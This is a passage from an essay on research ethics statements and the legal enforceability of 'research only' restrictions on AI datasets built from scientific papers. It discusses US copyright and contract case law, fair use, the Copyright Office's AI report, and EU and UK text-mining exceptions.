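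Making statements compulsory does not obviously improve them. ISMIR offered an optional extra page, and 37 of 133 papers included one. In six of those, the authors wrote only that an ethics board had approved the study. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, makes the statement mandatory, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI in 2024 and 2025 had one. Most of these were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the instructions. NIME asks authors about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, along with anything else that "helps ethically situate" the research, so those who covered only funding and consent were still following the instructions.

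The evidence for datasets built from papers is more limited and less encouraging. Pennekamp and colleagues checked 35 papers that used ogbn-arxiv and found that most had no ethics section. Among the few exceptions, three dismissed negative consequences, two of them without discussing privacy, and one argued that it involved no new data collection. That view may be sensible for a paper that tests an algorithm on a well-known graph, but it is harder to defend for other work based on arXiv. Pennekamp and colleagues found that studies of plagiarism and scientific misconduct often did not discuss ethics either, even though their results could damage a named person's career.

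The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that introduced AI systems able to carry out security attacks on their own. Researchers build these systems to test defences. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that others might misuse the system. In 15%, they reported a concrete measure to help prevent misuse or protect potential victims. In 91%, they described precautions that kept their own experiment under control.

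Researchers who acknowledged dual use reported concrete measures more often than those who did not, in 7 of 31 papers compared with 1 of 23. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but with so few papers, a real difference could easily go undetected. The audit also covers only what researchers chose to report. The most generous count, which includes any generic security advice and every unreleased program, raises the share of papers with some countermeasure to 70%.

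These systems are more obviously dangerous than a citation graph, so if the researchers who build them often only name the danger, there is little reason to expect more from people who release a table of review scores. Stricter requirements for ethics sections might not help either. Happe and Cito compared the papers with the 2026 rules of six security conferences and concluded that authors could satisfy most of the rules by documenting harms. All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers over ethics. One exception to the pattern is USENIX Security, which requires authors to list their mitigations or, if they have none, the risks they have left open.

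### The case for asking anyway

People who defend ethics statements tend to concede that many are bad. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists many reasons, including poor guidance, unclear purpose, the time they take and the biases of authors and referees. It nevertheless argues that data scientists can no longer presume that their work will benefit the world, and that impact statements oblige them to acknowledge some responsibility for that work and can give lay readers a guide to a new technology. Because this argument is about what researchers owe the public, low-quality statements do not refute it.

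There is also a more practical defence, best supported by the 17% in Nishi and colleagues' study. In those 76 projects, authors made changes such as removing identifiers, introducing consent or ethics board review, and changing who could get the data. They did so after a rejection, when the reviewer who had raised the concern could no longer affect the outcome. The flag may not have led to all of these changes, but if it led to even half, several dozen projects became safer or more considerate in return for some reviewers' time. A person whose name was removed from a dataset benefits even if the overall percentage is low.

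Rhetorical changes can have some value too, particularly for data. A warning about unreliable labels lets a careful user discount them, though it doesn't improve the labels. Boriceanu and colleagues' promised documentation would serve this purpose. It would not stop a careless user, or one who reads the warning and uses the labels anyway.

The critics mostly want to keep ethics statements and reviews but improve them. Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require a full page, show authors good examples, and perhaps collect the statement a week before the paper. Given what happened at NIME, the examples would probably matter more than the requirement. Barnett and colleagues also dislike the NeurIPS checklist, which they think teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit, and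 to have a first ethics review before submitting the full paper, while they can still change the data collection. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask what concrete steps prevent harm and what harm remains.

This last proposal would suit dataset papers well because a reviewer can check many of the answers, though nobody can check in advance whether users will follow the dataset's terms. In a few minutes, a reviewer can see whether the public files contain names, or whether the download page has the same terms as the paper.

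### Promises by authors and duties on users

Authors can keep a promise about their own conduct without anyone else's cooperation. For example, unarXive 2022 restricts access to its full dataset, and Pennekamp and colleagues did not release their code for finding leaks in source files. Boriceanu and colleagues say that nobody should use their results in hiring, but they depend on other people to comply.

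Conferences can punish breaches of the first kind of undertaking. Under its current rules, NeurIPS can investigate a breach of its Code of Ethics at any time, even after publication. It can revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions and share the authors' identities with other conferences. These penalties matter a good deal to academics but would hardly affect a recruitment agency.

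Conferences can also impose duties on dataset users, but only on researchers who want to publish. The NeurIPS code requires authors to respect the licences of the datasets they use, and says that anyone releasing data should state its intended use in the licence. ACL Rolling Review comes closest to enforcing a research-only restriction. Its checklist asks authors whether they used existing data consistently with its intended purpose, and whether the terms they set for their own dataset are compatible with the original access terms. In particular, anything derived from data accessed for research "should not be used outside of research contexts". Authors may answer "No" if they give a good reason, so even this checklist mainly requires an explanation.

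If the university team in the invented example had submitted its paper through ACL Rolling Review, it would have had to explain how it could release question-and-answer pairs under CC BY when some of the source papers forbid commercial use. A reviewer might have noticed that the license conflicted with the words "for research purposes only". Another academic group that built on the dataset would later face the same questions. But the engineer who downloaded the files for a company's research assistant doesn't have to submit a paper or fill in a checklist. The engineer has never read the team's ethics statement and promised nothing in it. Any duty the engineer has to stay within research must come from the law or from terms attached to the files, which are tagged CC BY, a license that allows commercial use.

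## When is a research-only restriction legally binding?

The maker of a dataset can restrict other people to research use either through a right it owns in the data, such as copyright, or through a contract. Such a right binds everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner, but much of what goes into a dataset cannot be owned. A contract can cover that material too, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

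Most of the rulings relevant to either method are American and concern telephone listings, song lyrics, software and social media posts, so applying them to datasets made from papers takes some guesswork.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of the terms AI companies attach to their models are probably unenforceable. A company probably has no copyright in a model's outputs, because no human wrote them. It probably also has no copyright in the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, because they are functional and an automated process sets them. The company must then rely on contract law and show that the user agreed to the terms and that federal copyright law does not override the agreement. Even then, it has no claim against people who got the model from somebody else. Henderson and Lemley knew of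 no model maker that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even though people had used openly released image models to make nonconsensual intimate images of others.

They say much less about datasets, which they discuss mainly to ask whether a company could claim a model's weights as a compilation of its training data. They are sceptical of that claim too. But a dataset's maker can have a stronger claim than a model's maker, because a person may have chosen the items one by one or written the labels by hand.

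### Is there a right to license?

Copyright protects an author's expression, including a creative selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the work of collecting names and numbers for a telephone directory does not by itself create a copyright, and that an alphabetical list of subscribers is not creative enough to qualify for one. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a federal appeals court accepted that a database of property assessments was original enough for copyright, but refused to let its owner block access to the public data inside it. Similarly, US copyright law lets anyone copy the citation links in ogbn-arxiv, because it is a fact that one paper cites another.

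Henderson and Lemley call the case for a compilation copyright in a typical training dataset "murky at best". Most makers gather whatever they can find and filter it with programs, and taking everything available is not creative. Any protection would cover only their deliberate filtering decisions. By that reasoning, Saier and colleagues have a weak claim to the selection of papers in unarXive 2022, which covers most of arXiv. A team that picked out 300 papers as models of good experimental design would have a much stronger claim.

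Text that people write for a dataset, such as questions or explanations, gets ordinary copyright. Text that a language model generates mostly doesn't, at least in the United States. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist" and will not register the output if the model determined its expression. A person can still own a creative selection of generated material. The Office registered the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* as a compilation while refusing protection for its individual AI-generated images. A team that generates questions and answers with a language model, as *SciMDR* does, might therefore be able to claim and license copyright only in its choice of questions.

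The European Union also has a database right, which can protect effort without creativity, unlike US copyright under *Feist*. If a maker based in the EU has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, it can forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of them for fifteen years. The EU's Court of Justice excludes money spent on creating the data, so a university that gathered and checked existing records might qualify, but the cost of generating questions with a language model might not count. The United States has no equivalent right, so a Munich university's dataset may have protection that an identical one from a Boston university would lack.

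Dataset makers can also infringe other people's database rights. Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, point out that university researchers built most early AI datasets by scraping the web (collecting pages automatically), which arguably infringed copyright or database rights in some countries.

Whatever rights the compiler has in the dataset, the original text of the papers still belongs to their authors or publishers.

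### When breaking a licence is infringement

Where copyright does exist, a research-only restriction can be strong. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source software licence were "enforceable copyright conditions". A user who ignores such a condition has no permission to copy, so the copying is an infringement. The owner doesn't have to prove that the user agreed to the terms. Someone who downloads the files from a third party's website still needs the owner's permission.

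US courts divide licence terms into conditions, which limit the permission itself, and covenants, which are promises about the user's behaviour. Breaking a covenant is at most a breach of contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is linked to one of the rights that copyright gives, such as the right to copy or distribute. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. Players who used it broke the game's rules but did not infringe its copyright by doing so.

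A term that allows people to copy handwritten annotations only for non-commercial research limits copying, and training a model on the annotations normally involves copying them. But a term that forbids using author rankings in hiring limits what people do after reading a table. An employer who looks up one candidate copies almost nothing, so the employer would probably not be infringing even if Boriceanu and colleagues had put their request into a licence and owned every number in their tables.

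### Did the user agree to anything?

If a dataset has no copyright to license, its maker needs a contract to make a research-only restriction binding, which requires the user's agreement. Some ways of asking for that agreement are legally much stronger than others.

| How the user meets the restriction | Evidence of agreement | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the paper | Usually none | No contract |
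| A notice on the download page | A conspicuous notice and an act that clearly shows assent, or proof that the user knew the terms | Depends on the page and the user |
| A box or button beside the terms | The click | Usually a contract |
| A data use agreement | The signature | A contract with an identified person or institution |

The main difficulty is giving users notice of the restriction. Henderson and Lemley report that most US courts enforce a website's terms if the site gives visitors reasonable notice of them, for instance through a conspicuous link on its front page. They consider this standard too lenient on companies, but many copies of datasets and models would fail even that test. People often re-upload them elsewhere with the terms changed or left out, so visitors to the new page don't see the original terms.

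Someone who knows a website's terms can be bound by them without clicking to accept them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California considered this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites and sells the results. X's terms prohibited scraping. Bright Data had accepted those terms when it registered an account, in or before February 2016, but argued that closing the account had since ended the contract. Judge William Alsup was not persuaded, because Bright Data had known the terms and kept scraping. He thought that many other visitors to X would not be bound by terms they had never clicked on.

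On this reasoning, a company whose lawyers have read a dataset's terms is in a worse position than one whose engineers never looked, which discourages companies from reading them. But a company's knowledge helps the dataset's maker only if the maker set terms in the first place. X presented its rules as conditions of using its site, whereas a sentence such as "for research purposes only" in a paper normally describes what the researchers want. Someone can remember that sentence without having accepted it as a term of the download.

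Whether a restriction is binding also depends on how the user got the data. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), the court rejected Meta's contract claim because Bright Data could collect public information from Facebook and Instagram without logging in to an account subject to the terms. A dataset maker who puts the terms behind a registration form but leaves the files at a public address could have the same problem.

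### People who got the data from somebody else

A contract binds only those who agree to it. Henderson and Lemley contrast this with intellectual property: "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Suppose a doctoral student signs an agreement, downloads a dataset, and posts it on a public site, where a company finds it. The student may have broken the agreement, but the company never agreed to it.

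A research-only restriction might bind everyone who later obtains the data, as a right of way over land binds each new owner, but courts dislike restrictions of this kind. When courts have accepted them, the terms were generally attached to a specific object or piece of software, so each new user encountered them. Plain data files carry nothing comparable, and where nobody owns the contents, there may be no property to attach the restriction to.

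The provider can still sue the student, but may recover little and cannot retrieve the data. It has a better chance against a company that arranged the leak. California law allows a claim for interfering with a contract if the defendant knew of the contract, intentionally induced someone to break it, and caused damage. A company that asks an academic partner to sign for a restricted dataset and pass it on could fall within that rule, but one that just finds a copy probably does not.

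### Does copyright law override the contract?

In the United States, a user can break a contract and still defeat a claim for breach, because federal copyright law preempts (displaces) some state-law claims, including some contract claims. The Copyright Act expressly preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright and that cover the same general kind of material. To decide whether a right is equivalent, most courts ask whether the claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in nature from a claim for copying.

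The ruling most favourable to dataset makers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM, with a licence inside the package that restricted it to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg sold access to the listings over the internet. Under *Feist*, the listings were free to copy, but the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because a copyright applies to the whole world while a "simple two-party contract" affects only the parties. The ruling is a very close precedent for a research-only restriction on data that nobody owns, and many courts have followed it.

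The Second Circuit, which covers New York, takes a different view. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions and displaying them in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. In 2022 the court threw out the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley think the Sixth Circuit and perhaps the Ninth, which covers California, agree with the Second. But they also cite a 2017 survey that listed the Ninth as following *ProCD*, so a litigant in California might reasonably prepare for either outcome.

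Preemption also applies to material that copyright does not protect. If Congress left facts free for everyone to use, a court may be unwilling to let a company restrict them with a notice. But in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that a claim over someone's ideas was not preempted because copyright does not cover ideas. Henderson and Lemley hope other judges will ignore that ruling.

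Judge Alsup applied a different preemption test in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. He asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct what Congress wanted the Copyright Act to achieve, rather than comparing the contract with copyright. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, so X may use the posts but has no right to stop others from using them. Enforcing the ban on scraping and selling would have given X that right. It would also have prevented copying that counts as fair use, and restricted facts that copyright doesn't protect, such as user names and follower counts. In May 2024, Alsup concluded that X was trying to build "its own private copyright system" and dismissed the claims.

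X filed a new complaint alleging that scrapers used fake accounts and forced it to buy 10–20% more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year. In the same district court's second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order (November 2024), Alsup let X pursue claims about how Bright Data gained access, but again rejected the claims about copying and selling. He gave the example of a historian who gathers facts and quotations from other people into a manuscript, and a second historian who copies only those facts and quotations. The first may feel cheated, and may have a claim if the second broke in to read the manuscript, but has no claim over the copying.

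The first historian is in a similar position to somebody who builds a dataset from papers. Both have put a lot of work into collecting other people's words and facts, but neither owns them. A university could still distinguish its case from X's. Alsup stressed that he was dealing with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A data use agreement negotiated between a university and a company fits the latter description. He also suggested that claims based on state privacy law might survive. X did mention its users' privacy, but he found that it was not really suing to protect it and was happy to allow copying "so long as it gets paid".

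Lawyers disagree about how far Alsup's ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* will spread. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, called it arguably a significant departure from many years of decisions based on the extra-element test. The law professor Guy Rub welcomed it in a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. He thought Alsup had finally asked the right question, and saw a practical advantage in avoiding the many Ninth Circuit cases in which the usual preemption defence had failed against contract claims. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, and Alsup noted that the Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled on the point. Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, filed in a California court in June 2025, raises much the same problem. Reddit sued over the collection of its users' posts,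 relying on contract and other state-law claims instead of copyright.

A research-only restriction falls between the terms that Henderson and Lemley expect to fail and those they think might survive. They consider bans on competition the most vulnerable. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating people, have a better chance because their purpose is to protect people rather than control copying. They are unsure about non-commercial terms. Such a term resembles a demand that commercial users pay, and courts usually enforce promises to pay. But Alsup counted X's wish for payment against it, and a flat ban on commercial use shuts out companies that would have paid. So if a dataset's maker worries that employers will judge job applicants by their review scores, a contract that forbids that use may be less likely to be preempted than one that says "research only".

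### Who can sue, and for what?

Only the owner of a copyright, or someone who holds an exclusive licence to it, can sue for infringement. arXiv, like X, has only a non-exclusive licence, so it cannot sue a company for copying the papers its authors post. A team that built a dataset from CC BY papers cannot sue for copying those papers either. The author or publisher would have to sue, and could ask for damages and an order to stop the copying.

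A contract claim belongs to the parties, and US courts normally award money to cover a proven loss. Under California law, a breach that causes no damage is not actionable, which is one reason X's first complaint failed. A university that gives a dataset away will find it hard to quantify a loss, because it loses no sales when a company uses the data commercially. If the files sit on a free hosting service, the university can't claim that downloads burdened its servers either.

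The university would probably want a court to order that the data be deleted or no longer used. Courts can order somebody to carry out a contract, but seldom do. Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, describes a case that tests how far courts will go in making such orders. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation, sued the television maker Vizio over code under the GPL, an open-source licence that requires those who distribute such software to share its source code. The Conservancy, which didn't write the code, asked only for an order to release the source, not for damages. In May 2024 the case was waiting for trial in a state court. Meeker thought that Alsup's approach to preemption might give Vizio a ground for appeal, since an open-source licence, like a website's terms, is a standard document offered to everyone.

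There are also tactical reasons not to sue. Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies avoid enforcing their terms partly because they scrape other people's websites themselves. A lawsuit could set a precedent against a company's own terms if it loses, or against its own scraping if it wins. A university that sued over a dataset built from thousands of papers could likewise face questions about whether it had permission to copy them.

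### What counts as non-commercial?

Even a user who has clearly agreed to a restriction may not know what it forbids. Benjamin and colleagues reviewed the licences of datasets that AI researchers commonly use and found that the licences use "commercial", "research" and "academic" with little explanation. The problems they describe are real, although several of them worked at Element AI, a company that needed to know which data it could use, and so had an interest in clearer and perhaps more generous terms.

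A scientist at a for-profit company may do fundamental research and publish all of it. That work may be indistinguishable from a professor's, and the professor's university may patent discoveries and sell licences to them. A restriction that depends on who employs the researcher excludes the company scientist and admits the professor, but one that depends on the purpose of the research could do the opposite.

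A research-only restriction is harder to apply when the use changes over time. Suppose a student trains a model on a research-only dataset, writes a thesis about it, and two years later founds a company that sells the model. The training was research when it happened. Benjamin and colleagues ask whether somebody can reclassify a use afterwards, and who would decide. The dataset's owner might be tempted to reinterpret the terms once there is money to be made. Benjamin and colleagues also imagine a company that trains a model for a charity and then wants to use it for other customers, or gets good publicity from the project.

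"Academic research" is ambiguous because "academic" can describe either where research is done or what kind of research it is. In most technical fields, research is the first stage of developing a product, so a company may not be able to tell from a research-only restriction when it has to stop using the dataset.

Under the standard Creative Commons non-commercial licences, what matters is whether a use is primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment, so the user's employer is not decisive. This helps a company scientist who publishes everything, but it is less help to a student who founds a company, since people can disagree about what the student primarily intended and when. Courts often interpret an unclear standard contract against the party that wrote it, which in this case is the dataset's maker.

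Benjamin and colleagues think the confusion favors careless companies, which go ahead and use the data, over careful ones, which give up data they were probably entitled to use. They expect small and medium-sized firms to suffer most, because a new start-up has little to lose and a very large company can afford a lawsuit. They offer no measurements, but the incentives they describe are plausible. They propose the Montreal Data License, which replaces the single word "use" with separately defined uses.

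### One dataset under conflicting terms

Sometimes a dataset's terms contradict one another. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (Wu, Wang and Rus, 2025) presents a dataset of 119,178 symptom descriptions, written as if by patients and labelled with 118 diagnoses. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues state that they release the dataset and its code under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. Two sentences later, they "explicitly restrict" the dataset to "non-commercial, research-only applications". This dataset comes from hospital discharge notes, but the mistake would be just as easy to make with one built from papers.

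The code's licensing is also inconsistent. One appendix puts the code under CC BY, while another puts the training scripts, inference code and preprocessing utilities under Apache-2.0, a software licence. The rules for the fine-tuned model are strict and clear. Only researchers who have completed a training course, signed a data use agreement and obtained credentials from PhysioNet, the repository that holds the original hospital records, may download it.

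A company that used the dataset commercially would point to the CC BY licence, which the licensor can't withdraw from anyone who follows its terms. Wu and colleagues would point to the restriction, and might add that the company must have read it, since both statements are in the same paragraph. The company seems to have the better argument, because CC BY is a complete legal document with a settled meaning and the restriction is one sentence. But a court could reasonably decide from that sentence that Wu and colleagues didn't mean to permit commercial use.

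A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions, so in the United States there may be no copyright in them to license. But PhysioNet's agreement for the original hospital records still binds the people who signed it. If it limits what they may publish, adding a CC BY label does not release them from it.

### The hypothetical dataset

The university team in the invented example made the same mistake, but put the restriction in its paper and the CC BY tag on the page where the company's engineer downloaded the files.

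The team has few rights of its own in the dataset. A language model wrote the 50,000 questions and answers, so under US law the team probably has no copyright in their wording. It might own the selection if its members used some judgment in choosing the papers or the questions, but not if they took every paper that matched a keyword. The team has licensed whatever it owns under CC BY, so the engineer may use the files commercially as long as the team is credited. A European team might also have a database right, but version 4.0 of CC BY licenses that too.

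A contract claim would not help the team either, because the engineer saw no restriction, clicked on nothing and signed nothing. If the engineer had read the paper first, the team could compare this to Bright Data's knowledge of X's terms, but the files came with a licence that permitted what the engineer did. The team would also struggle to show a loss. A court would probably reject the claim before reaching the question of preemption.

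If the team had instead required users to tick a box promising research-only use, and left off the CC BY tag, the engineer would have entered a contract. The team might then win in Chicago, under *ProCD*, but lose in New York, where the Second Circuit ruled against Genius. The team would still have no contract with a company that found the files on someone else's page. Its best hope would be a signed agreement between the university and the company, especially one that named the permitted project and defined commercial use.

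The papers' authors own rights that the team could not license away, and their claims depend on what the dataset contains. If an answer states in new words that an algorithm runs faster on sparse graphs, it uses only a fact from the paper, so the author has no copyright claim, whichever licence the paper carried. If the team also included the paragraph from which it drew the answer, it copied the author's expression, and the paper's licence matters.

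If the paper is under CC BY, the team and the engineer may both copy the paragraph if they credit the author. Crediting only the team is not enough. If the paper's licence forbids commercial use, it may allow the team's copying but not the company's. If the paper is under arXiv's own licence, which covers only arXiv, neither has the author's permission. The CC BY tag doesn't change any of this, and an engineer who trusted it can still infringe copyright without knowing it.

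The engineer can probably ignore the restriction in the team's paper, but may be infringing the rights of authors whose licences the download page didn't list. Whether the company needs those authors' permission depends on fair use in the United States and on text-mining exceptions elsewhere.

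## What does the law allow or forbid whatever the dataset's terms say?

In the United States, the company in the invented example may not need the authors' permission. Copying that counts as fair use doesn't require a licence, so a research-only licence can't restrict it. The standard Creative Commons licences include a clause to that effect. A contract can still bind the people who agreed to it, subject to the disputes about preemption.

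Other laws restrict use even where the dataset's terms don't. A user who has every author's permission can still break the law when handling personal data, and a few statutes limit copies to research even if the terms don't mention it.

### Fair use of a research dataset

US courts decide whether copying is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on the work's market. The user must prove the use was fair. On the first factor, courts mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled on this ground that Google could scan whole books to build a search engine for them.

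A fair use defence is somewhat easier for datasets made from papers, because papers are mostly factual, which helps on the second factor, and a dataset can't take many sales from papers that arXiv gives away. But a research purpose doesn't guarantee that the defence will succeed. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a scientist at the oil company photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal for his files. Although he was doing research, the Second Circuit held that the copying was unfair, partly because the photocopies served the same purpose as the journal and Texaco could have paid for a licence.

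The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, issued in a pre-publication version in May 2025, discusses datasets that start out as research and treats the making of an AI system as a series of separate acts. One organisation may compile and distribute a dataset, another may copy it to train a model, and a third may copy the resulting weights. Any of these acts may be commercial while the others are not, so a university's copying can be fair use even if a company's later copying of the same files is not.

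In the Office's view, the purpose of the copying matters more than the copier's legal status. If a company with a large research arm trained a model to test a new technique, published a paper and never sold anything, the link to its profits might be too remote to make the copying commercial. A non-profit that sells subscriptions to its dataset is using it commercially, even if its goals are charitable.

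The Office also considered what critics call data laundering, in which a commercial developer relies on a dataset that someone else built for research. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Office that AI companies fund universities and non-profits to build datasets "under the guise of" research and then use the results in their own products. An association of intellectual property lawyers replied that the source of funding plays no meaningful role in fair use law. The Office took a position closer to the critics' view, writing that the parties' financial relationships are relevant to whether a data transfer hides a commercial benefit.

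By that approach, the university team in the invented example is not laundering data, because it has no connection with the company whose engineer downloaded its files. The company's own copying is still commercial. If the company had paid for the dataset in advance, a court might treat the team's copying as commercial too, and the phrase "for research purposes only" in the paper would be weak evidence against a funding agreement.

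Fair use also depends on what the company builds. The Office considers training most transformative when the model is meant for research, or for a closed task that doesn't replace the original works. It is more doubtful about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. The use is less likely to be transformative if the answer summarises the documents instead of linking to them. Many AI research assistants summarise papers this way. A summary in new words may not infringe copyright, but a company that relies on fair use for the copies made to produce it has a weaker case than one that only searches and links.

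The Office thinks that copying a model's weights may also infringe copyright if the model has memorised substantial protected text from its training data. That would affect people who download a finished model and never see the dataset or its terms.

Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, explains that even a final version of the Office's report would not bind courts, though it could persuade them. The government tried to remove the head of the Office soon after the report appeared. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend a ruling that let her stay, so the Office could still publish a final version. Lowenstein Sandler also notes that some of the Office's ideas about market harm are new, such as the suggestion that a model can damage an author's market by imitating the author's style. Copyright doesn't protect style, and courts have not clearly adopted the idea. If they did,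 it could help the scholars whose reasoning Deng and Liu turned into instructions for a bot.

### Training a competitor: *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that sold a search engine for lawyers. According to Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". This training data closely resembled a question-and-answer dataset made from papers.

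The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The passages labelled "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross's search engine was not generative AI. It never showed anyone a headnote, and its answers consisted entirely of passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

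Ross lost anyway. The lower court compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with the questions and the judicial opinions. For 2,243 of them, it found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In September 2026 the Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the ruling as calling the use "minimally transformative at best". Training was only an intermediate step towards a product that did much the same job as Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, which its executives hoped to replace.

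The ruling helps anyone who writes summaries or labels by hand and sells a product based on them. It is less useful to a university that gives its dataset away, because a company can hardly take customers from it. Researchers whose papers are in the dataset would face a similar difficulty, because a tool that helps chemists search the literature competes with other search tools, and perhaps with review articles, more than with any single paper. The ruling also leaves open what happens when a company uses a dataset that somebody else built independently. Ross had commissioned its memos, and on appeal it did not dispute that the contractor's copying counted as its own.

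Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are very few ways to express its idea. The objection matters for science because a finding such as "the algorithm runs in linear time" can be phrased in only a few ways. Westlaw's editors were told to follow the judges' language in general, so the headnotes were a hard case, but the court thought that choosing what to include and how to phrase it took enough creativity for copyright. On the same reasoning, a dataset maker who copies a paper's one-sentence statement of a result is probably safe, but merger helps less as the copied passage includes more context and explanation.

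Other courts may limit the ruling to direct competitors. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit took care to say the case was not about generative AI, and that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately.

### Where the copies came from: *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A federal trial court in California had reached a very different result on training a year earlier. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup, who also decided the dispute between X and Bright Data, assessed the copies used for training separately from those Anthropic kept in a central library.

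Sookman (2025) reproduces Alsup's summary of the ruling, which held that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair, because the scans merely replaced the paper copies, but the company had no right to use pirated copies for its library. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) quotes another passage from the order, in which Alsup described such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the user makes a transformative use of the copies and discards them at once. He added that he didn't need to rely on that rule, since Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them again.

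The parties settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. According to the court-authorised *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book and to destroy the downloaded files. It also stated that no commercially released model had the pirated collections in its training data. A different judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them.

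Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an account by lawyers for the authors, says that the settlement covers only past acts and does not license future training. The settlement also doesn't release claims about the models' output. It required Anthropic to destroy files, which is a more useful remedy than payment for many rights holders, but it did not require Anthropic to destroy any model.

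The main lesson for anyone building a dataset from papers is to get the papers lawfully. arXiv lets anyone download its files, so a team that uses them avoids the problem that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. If the team fills gaps in its collection from a pirate library, it faces that problem again, and its research purpose might not protect it. That sum may overstate the risk, though. According to the notice, US law allows between $200 and $150,000 per infringed work without proof of the actual loss, but those damages generally depend on prompt registration with the Copyright Office, and the settlement covered only registered books. Authors have little reason to register a paper they post on arXiv, so most would have to prove a financial loss, which might be close to nothing for a free paper.

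### Text mining in Europe and elsewhere

European law deals with the same problem through exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The Copyright Office describes two in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining for any purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. UK law has one exception for computer analysis, which covers only non-commercial research.

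| Rule | Who may mine | Purpose | Can the rights holder forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives with lawful access | Scientific research | No; contrary contract terms are unenforceable |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Any | Yes, by an express reservation |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research | No; contrary contract terms are unenforceable |

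The last column means that some restrictions on datasets are void against researchers in Europe. If a university in Munich subscribes to a journal, a clause that forbids automated analysis cannot stop its researchers from mining the articles. Under copyright and database rights, the same would apply to a dataset released "for teaching only" or "not for machine learning". A plain research-only restriction is still valid, because it forbids only uses that Article 3 doesn't allow. A stricter one that bars any project with an industrial partner might be void, since the directive's preamble says that universities can use the exception in partnerships with companies.

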